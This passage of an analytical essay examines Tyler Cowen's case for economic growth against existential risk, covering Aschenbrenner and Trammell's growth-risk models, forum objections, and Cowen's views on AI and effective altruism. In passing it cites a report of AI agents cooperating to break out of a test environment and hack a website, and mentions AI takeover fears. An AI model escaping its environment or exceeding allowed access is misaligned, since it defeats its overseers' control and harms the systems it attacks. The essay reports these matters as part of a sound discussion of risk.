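Faster growth lowers total risk in this model because each year in a dangerous stage of development adds some risk, and a faster-growing society spends fewer years there. Suppose a stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year. Over 100 years the total risk is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If society gets through the same stage in 50 years, the total is about 9.5%. Nuclear arsenals are a fair example, since an accident or a war could happen in any year they exist.

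Other risks come from an invention itself. Suppose progress requires ten inventions, each with a 2% chance of ending civilisation when somebody first uses it. The total risk is again about 18%, whether the inventions take 100 years or 50, unless the pace changes the odds for each one. If slower progress gave people time to halve each risk to 1%, the total would fall to about 9.6%, so delay could reduce risk as much here as faster progress did in the previous example.

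This is part of the reasoning behind differential technological development, an idea that Aschenbrenner takes from Bostrom. The aim is to develop protective technologies earlier and dangerous ones later, rather than speed up or slow down everything. A vaccine, for example, is much more useful if it arrives before an engineered virus than after it. General economic growth tends to speed up both kinds of technology and may not change the order in which they arrive.

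When Wiblin asked whether people should work on technologies that particularly reduce the risk of catastrophes such as climate change, Cowen said "absolutely". But he also showed how hard it can be to tell which technologies are protective. Better batteries help with green energy but might also let one person carry a far more destructive weapon than a gun. Surveillance might stop terrorists, but he thought it corrupts rulers and makes coups more likely.

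### What the Forum made of it

Aschenbrenner asked for feedback in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the post that accompanied the draft, and received plenty. Several readers were enthusiastic, and the post won an EA Forum Prize. One commenter worried that others were changing their views substantially based on only a simple model.

Some of the doubts were about timing. In the simulation, faster growth raises the hazard for hundreds of years before lowering it. A reader who expects advanced AI to settle humanity's fate within 20 to 100 years would therefore expect faster growth only to increase the hazard in that time. Another commenter replied that with different settings the rise and fall could take decades, but agreed that the long-run benefits would never arrive if AI came first.

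The same reader asked what would happen if growth stopped for 1,000 years. In the model the hazard stays the same, but the reader expected it to drop, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The reply was that most of today's risk probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. As a rough guess, if the hazard is now 1% a century, a halt might lower it to 0.8%. The disagreement is about how much of the risk comes from future inventions. The larger that share is, the better the case for slowing down.

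Another commenter objected to the assumption that the world spends the right amount on safety, because competing countries may behave very differently. I think this is the most damaging objection. Aschenbrenner admits in the draft that safety is a global public good, so real spending is probably too low, but he defends the assumption as a rough guide to what institutions will aim for in the long run. However, a country that builds weapons because it fears its neighbours won't necessarily stop when everyone gets richer. Wiblin's Soviet example is one such case, and the hazard equation doesn't represent this behaviour.

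Wiblin's point about neglect also applies if the world spends too little on safety. A reader asked whether, in that case, spending more on it would do much more good than raising growth. Aschenbrenner replied that this "could definitely be the case" and that he did not know which was better. His model suggests that growth may help humanity survive, which is a much weaker claim than saying longtermists should work on growth.

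### The later versions

Philip Trammell, the Oxford economist who had supervised the draft, became its co-author. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), he and Aschenbrenner replaced most of the original model. They thank Cowen, among others, for comments and cite his 1992 paper with Parfit.

They first set economics aside. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and progress passes through each level once, then faster progress means less time at every level and less total risk. The exception is a world that never becomes safe, where catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress would not prevent catastrophe, because even a small constant hazard eventually leads to one. Sending the world back to 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

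They then let society give up some consumption for safety. Technology now advances at a steady rate that the model takes as given, so the results no longer depend on population growth or on how productive research is. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1, and most of the evidence they cite supports a value in that range. They also assume that a society could always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all additional output on safety. If it couldn't, the hopeless case would still apply, and catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to nothing.

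In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's new simulation, the chance of survival is about 65%, up from 19.3% in the earlier one, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points. Both simulations start from a hazard of roughly 0.1% today, but in the new one the hazard starts to fall after about 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose that date partly to make the graph clear, so the higher chance of survival is not evidence that the world is safer.

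These results support Cowen less than he might like. They concern the chance of avoiding catastrophe for good, and he thinks that a devastating war is certain given enough time. If that war would end civilisation, as his short time horizon suggests, the chance is zero at any growth rate, and what matters is how long civilisation lasts. Faster growth can shorten that time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that when γ is below 1, a society that stops growing early, at a low level of risk, may last longer on average than one that grows quickly to a permanently higher level. A society that stopped at a hazard of 0.001% a year, for example, would last 100,000 years on average.

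A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* made a similar point, suspecting that the case for speed fails if the peak of the risk curve is high enough. The height of the peak matters a great deal to someone who would settle for humanity lasting 100,000 years, but not to someone who wants it to last indefinitely, because halving the time spent at every point on the curve halves the total hazard however high the peak is.

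The 2024 version also covers risks that come from inventing things. For these, the hazard depends on the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is one, each invention carries the same risk however many arrive together, and doubling the speed leaves the risk in the earlier example at 18%. If the power is two, simultaneous inventions make each other more dangerous, and doubling the speed raises the risk to 33%. Both figures are for a fixed safety policy. When society can respond by spending more on safety, speed reduces risk in a considerably wider range of cases, but it can still increase risk in others.

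Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which speeding up technology is fatal. Suppose safety measures improve as time passes, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology advances slowly enough, the total hazard stays finite and humanity may survive. If it advances faster than the safety measures can offset, the total hazard becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. This closely resembles Wiblin's worry about wisdom. If treaties and good judgement take decades to develop however rich people are, faster growth leaves less time to develop them.

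In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, since some risky technology already exists. They look instead for the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk, and find that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. A 2025 post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, contains only the abstract and the comment "Self-recommending".

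A best growth rate above zero supports Cowen's case for growth, but it also fits Wiblin's 2018 suggestion that safety might require enough growth rather than as much as possible. Cowen replied that 2.7% was nowhere near too fast. He may well have been right, but neither he nor Wiblin had estimated the limit, and it could be quite different for nuclear weapons, which are dangerous every year, than for a technology that nobody has built yet.

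## AI risk, personal duty and Cowen's view of effective altruism

Effective altruists worried about AI more than any other invention. They feared that people would build systems more capable than themselves, that these systems would pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody could then stop them. In 2018–2020, 80,000 Hours ranked AI at or near the top of the problems it urged readers to work on. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance that AI beyond human control would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. Ord offered these figures as his own judgements, accurate only to a rough order of magnitude.

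On figures like these, much of the risk comes with a single invention, and growth probably brings it closer by paying for chips, data centres and researchers. If, for illustration, such AI arrives once the world economy is 2.2 times its present size, that takes about 40 years at 2% growth and about 27 at 3%. The earlier arrival does no harm if work on controlling AI speeds up by the same proportion, but there would be about 13 fewer years to negotiate treaties, which move slowly. The kind of growth matters too, since a cheap malaria vaccine would make poor countries richer without doing much to advance AI.

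### What Cowen has said about AI

Wiblin did not raise this worry with Cowen in 2018. They talked about AI several times, but not about people losing control of it. Wiblin did not name AI even when he listed ways humanity might end, from nuclear war to permanent totalitarianism.

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen treated AI partly as a source of growth. He thought growth came in spurts, each beginning with a technology that has many uses and fading once people have exploited most of them. Fossil fuels and machines produced one spurt, and he expected the internet and AI to produce another, though they were "not quite here yet".

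He was more worried about surveillance. He counted AI that recognises people's faces, or even the way they walk, among the two or three biggest issues facing the world. Wiblin suggested that a government might use such tools to make bad values permanent, and Cowen called that one of his big worries. Longtermists would class a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so his view here was close to theirs.

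Cowen's best-known remark about AI came when Wiblin returned to the idea of sending machine intelligence into space. Cowen replied that we could already send "really good cash registers" to Jupiter, but that he wouldn't think of them as life. He accepted that a self-aware computer must be possible, because people are computers and are self-aware. But he thought it was very far away and might need biological materials, and he described the AI of the time as "very powerful cash registers". His answer is about consciousness, but an AI system can be dangerous without feeling anything, just as it can win at chess without feelings. The comparison to cash registers also fits later AI systems poorly. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face.

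In a December 2022 lecture on effective altruism for the University of St Andrews, Cowen said he could see the case for stopping AI if somebody could stop it everywhere with a magic wand. Since nobody can, he thought the choice was whether the United States or China developed it first, and he wanted the United States to go "full steam ahead". He did not expect much from alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Even if it worked in 97% of cases, he said, the systems in the other 3% could reproduce and take over. He also suspected that people working on alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it might do.

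The 97% example fits poorly with "full steam ahead". If countries build twenty powerful systems and each independently has a 97% chance of being safe, the chance that all twenty are safe is only 54%. An American system that nobody can control is no better than a Chinese one. The example gives both countries a reason to build fewer such systems, so Cowen's case for racing has to depend on his belief that they won't.

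Three months later he set out his view at more length in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody had much idea what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also argued that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which many things fit together, so people who argue about AI for long enough tend to become gloomier. He still supported constructive work on alignment and had funded some through Emergent Ventures. But he concluded that "we should take the plunge", because he thought the long period of American safety and slow technological change was ending anyway, and refusing to build AI would bring upheaval without the benefits.

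Cowen is probably right that disaster is easier to imagine than success, but the rest of his argument is weaker. Unlikely scenarios can add up. Fifty separate ways of losing control, each with a 0.2% chance and no overlap, come to 10%, which is Ord's figure. A LessWrong reader, commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, pointed out that engineers can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing the long-run effects of nuclear power. Cowen also predicted in his post that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, which is hard to square with his radical agnosticism. And he had argued in *Stubborn Attachments* that very large stakes should guide people's choices despite deep uncertainty, and extinction is surely a large enough stake.

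By 2025 Cowen was writing mostly about how fast AI would take off. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argued that slow-moving sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government, take up a growing share of the economy and will be slow to use AI well. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators still have to approve the drugs. Where people and AI work together, the weakest member of the team may determine the result, and that will increasingly be the human. He also noted that electricity took up to forty years to spread. He guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, but stressed that he was not pessimistic about what the technology itself could do.

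An extra half a point of growth would make little difference from year to year, but over about 220 years it would triple income relative to what it would otherwise have been, the kind of difference the book treats as clearly decisive. But the argument is about how quickly AI makes people richer, and it applies much less to danger. A regulator must approve a new drug before it helps anyone, but a person using AI for a cyberattack needs no approval, and neither would an AI system acting on its own.

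Cowen seems to have kept to this estimate. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, reproduces the description of one of his keynotes, in which human bottlenecks limit growth to about 2.5%, up from 2%. Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use, according to Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). Yglesias answered that they had, and that most of the investment advice he had heard from them was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful whether or not it then kills everyone. That seems a good reply, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so share prices are a poor guide to the chance of it.

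### What he thought of effective altruism

Cowen cut existential risk from the book, though he endorsed most of what effective altruists had written about it since the American judge Richard Posner published one of the first books on the subject. Cowen told Wiblin that he began heavily editing his own book as soon as Posner's appeared.

Leaving a subject alone because others already cover it is close to how an effective altruist would choose a topic. Wiblin explained that the movement looks for problems that are large, neglected and plausibly solvable. Cowen used a similar test for Emergent Ventures, turning down some good proposals because they would be funded elsewhere. But the argument for growth can be neglected even if work on growth is not, so neglect is a better reason to write about growth than to make a career of it.

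Cowen complained more sharply about a talk on effective altruism that Parfit gave not long before he died. As Cowen remembered it, Parfit spoke for perhaps 90 minutes only about redistribution and never mentioned economic growth, the gains in emerging economies or China. Cowen wasn't sure that anything in the talk was false, but he thought the omission made all of it misleading. This is a fair criticism of a talk about helping the poor, but it doesn't apply to effective altruists who put extinction first, because they were not asking for redistribution instead of growth.

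In July 2022 Cowen interviewed William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's leaders, for the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*. Cowen said that effective altruists spend too much time on optimisation, such as working out how many chickens are worth a cow. He would rather they tried to improve institutions and management, which depend on culture and are much harder to measure. MacAskill largely agreed, and said that a movement full of scientists and engineers will tend to prefer technological fixes. He also thought that longtermism should eventually become support for things with a good record, including innovation, democracy and trust. By then the two held fairly similar views on what to do next, though MacAskill said he would focus less on growth itself.

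Cowen opened his St Andrews lecture by praising effective altruism. He said that it attracted more talented young people than any other movement he knew, and that traditional charity was so bad that any serious attempt to improve on it deserved credit. He fully supported the part of the movement that buys malaria nets and prepares for pandemics, but had doubts about the part that had made existential risk its central concern.

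### How much people owe the future

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who walks past a drowning child must save the child, even if doing so ruins their coat, and that people in rich countries have the same kind of duty to distant strangers. Cowen asks his readers to care about strangers in the distant future. Because he thinks small changes in growth affect billions of lives, his view might seem to require sacrifices as large as Singer's, or larger.

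Cowen told Wiblin that people have a duty to promote growth, but that for most of them it means "leading a pretty selfish life". He said they should try to earn more, have a family, raise their children well, and look for improvements at the margin. He thought it was a point in his theory's favour that this advice does not sound crazy. Singer's approach, as Cowen described it, would send all the doctors to Africa, which they won't agree to and shouldn't be forced to do.

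Wiblin objected that if the long run matters so much, the consequences of what people do are far larger than they realise, and ought to weigh on them more. Cowen first answered as a matter of persuasion. People who hear that everything they do will change the world get angry and stop listening, and they can handle only so much calculation anyway. Wiblin then took that problem away. He asked about people who already have moral concerns and will not misread the argument, but who take holidays, or could start a business or work for economic reform and don't. Do they have a duty to do more? "Absolutely", said Cowen, who tries to hire such people. He gave the same answer when Wiblin asked whether people should give away most of their income if that turned out to be the best way to raise growth or stabilise civilisation. (He added that a rich person can sometimes do more good by investing the money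 and giving away a larger sum later.)

After these answers, Cowen and Singer disagree little about how much morality can ask. They still disagree about facts and about what it is useful to tell people. Cowen may well be right that most people would do more for growth by being good at their jobs than by giving them up for a cause. But for a talented person with real alternatives, his principle could be as demanding as Singer's. Cowen said he might do more good himself by devoting his life to a single topic, as Singer more or less has, but it would bore him and he wasn't going to try. He called that choice selfish.

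Some of his advice is further from common sense. He wanted everyone to give up alcohol voluntarily, even people whose drinking does no harm, to set an example for those it ruins.

### Why he gave existential risk less weight

In a 2021 thread on the EA Forum, readers tried to explain why Cowen still put growth first when he had evidently heard the arguments about existential risk. One commenter suggested that he might think stagnation riskier than growth, or that he might be "Straussian", after the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who believed that many great writers hid their real views from most readers. The commenter also hinted that Cowen might doubt whether anyone can compare value across worlds as different as ours and a settled galaxy.

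Cowen's 2018 warning about an end to American growth supports the suggestion about stagnation, but he hardly mentioned the subject at St Andrews. The dangers he named there were a nuclear war over Ukraine or Taiwan and a Chinese lead in AI.

There is better evidence that he shapes his message. He told Wiblin that the book has "a Straussian undercurrent", and that he offered a hopeful vision partly because frightening voters tends to backfire. He also agreed that he had become more critical of effective altruism once other people appreciated its virtues. This explains why a book for the general public says so little about extinction, but not why he used the lecture to tell an audience interested in effective altruism that he was sceptical of the movement's "extreme emphasis" on existential risk. He admitted to playing the troll when he talks to effective altruists, but added, "I'm not making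 up stuff I don't believe." If he had privately shared their priorities, he would have had little reason to argue against them there.

The lecture best fits the doubt about comparing value. Cowen imagined an invasion by aliens who would be happier with the Earth's resources than we are. Virtually everyone, he said, would fight for the humans without doing the calculation. He concluded that moral judgement can never be wholly impartial, although he thinks people should be much more impartial than they are now. He then discussed Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the idea that a vast enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than 200 billion lives as rich as Goethe's. Cowen answered that creatures who hear a little muzak, eat a spoonful of potato and die are not living human lives, and that there is no common unit for comparing their well-being with ours. He thinks much the same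 of a future with trillions of uploaded minds. He values the possibility but doubts that anyone can calculate what it is worth.

MacAskill had already objected to this kind of limit in the interview that July. If adding up lives is right when choosing between saving one person and saving ten, he asked, at what number does it stop being right: a thousand, a million, a billion? Cowen's answer at St Andrews partly avoids the question, because he draws the line where beings stop being recognisably human, which is also blurred but less arbitrary than a particular number.

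It also helps him less than he might hope. It weakens Bostrom's argument, which depends on enormous numbers of future lives, but extinction this century would kill about eight billion people who are human in every ordinary sense. A 10% chance of that means 800 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate therefore has an overwhelming reason to work on AI risk, even without counting future lives.

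Cowen's position therefore depends on disagreeing about the risks themselves. He said in the lecture that he was at least fifty times more worried about nuclear war than some effective altruists who worry more about AI. Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers only a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. Cowen agreed that a major nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but he thought it would set them back many millennia, with no obvious way to recover and no defence against an asteroid. In 2018 he had guessed that the chance of two countries exchanging nuclear weapons within 30 years was "easily" 5%, which comes to about 16% over a century. For Ord's figure to be right as well, humanity could fail to recover from only about one such exchange in 160. That is believable if most exchanges would be small and survivors would usually rebuild,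 but Cowen doubts that survivors would rebuild.

His remaining reason is that he sees little that effective altruists can usefully add. He did not think they had any special insight into preventing a war over Taiwan, which is ordinary foreign policy. On AI, one participant in the 2021 thread said Cowen had privately raised the risk of falling behind less cautious developers. The participant thought this was a reason to work quickly on safe AI and hard on international cooperation. Cowen dismissed such cooperation in his 2023 post, arguing that countries could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He had been more hopeful in 2018, when Wiblin asked him whether the United States and China might jointly control technologies that could cause extinction. He pointed to the effort to secure loose Soviet nuclear weapons and called the amount of cooperation over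 nuclear weapons "remarkable".
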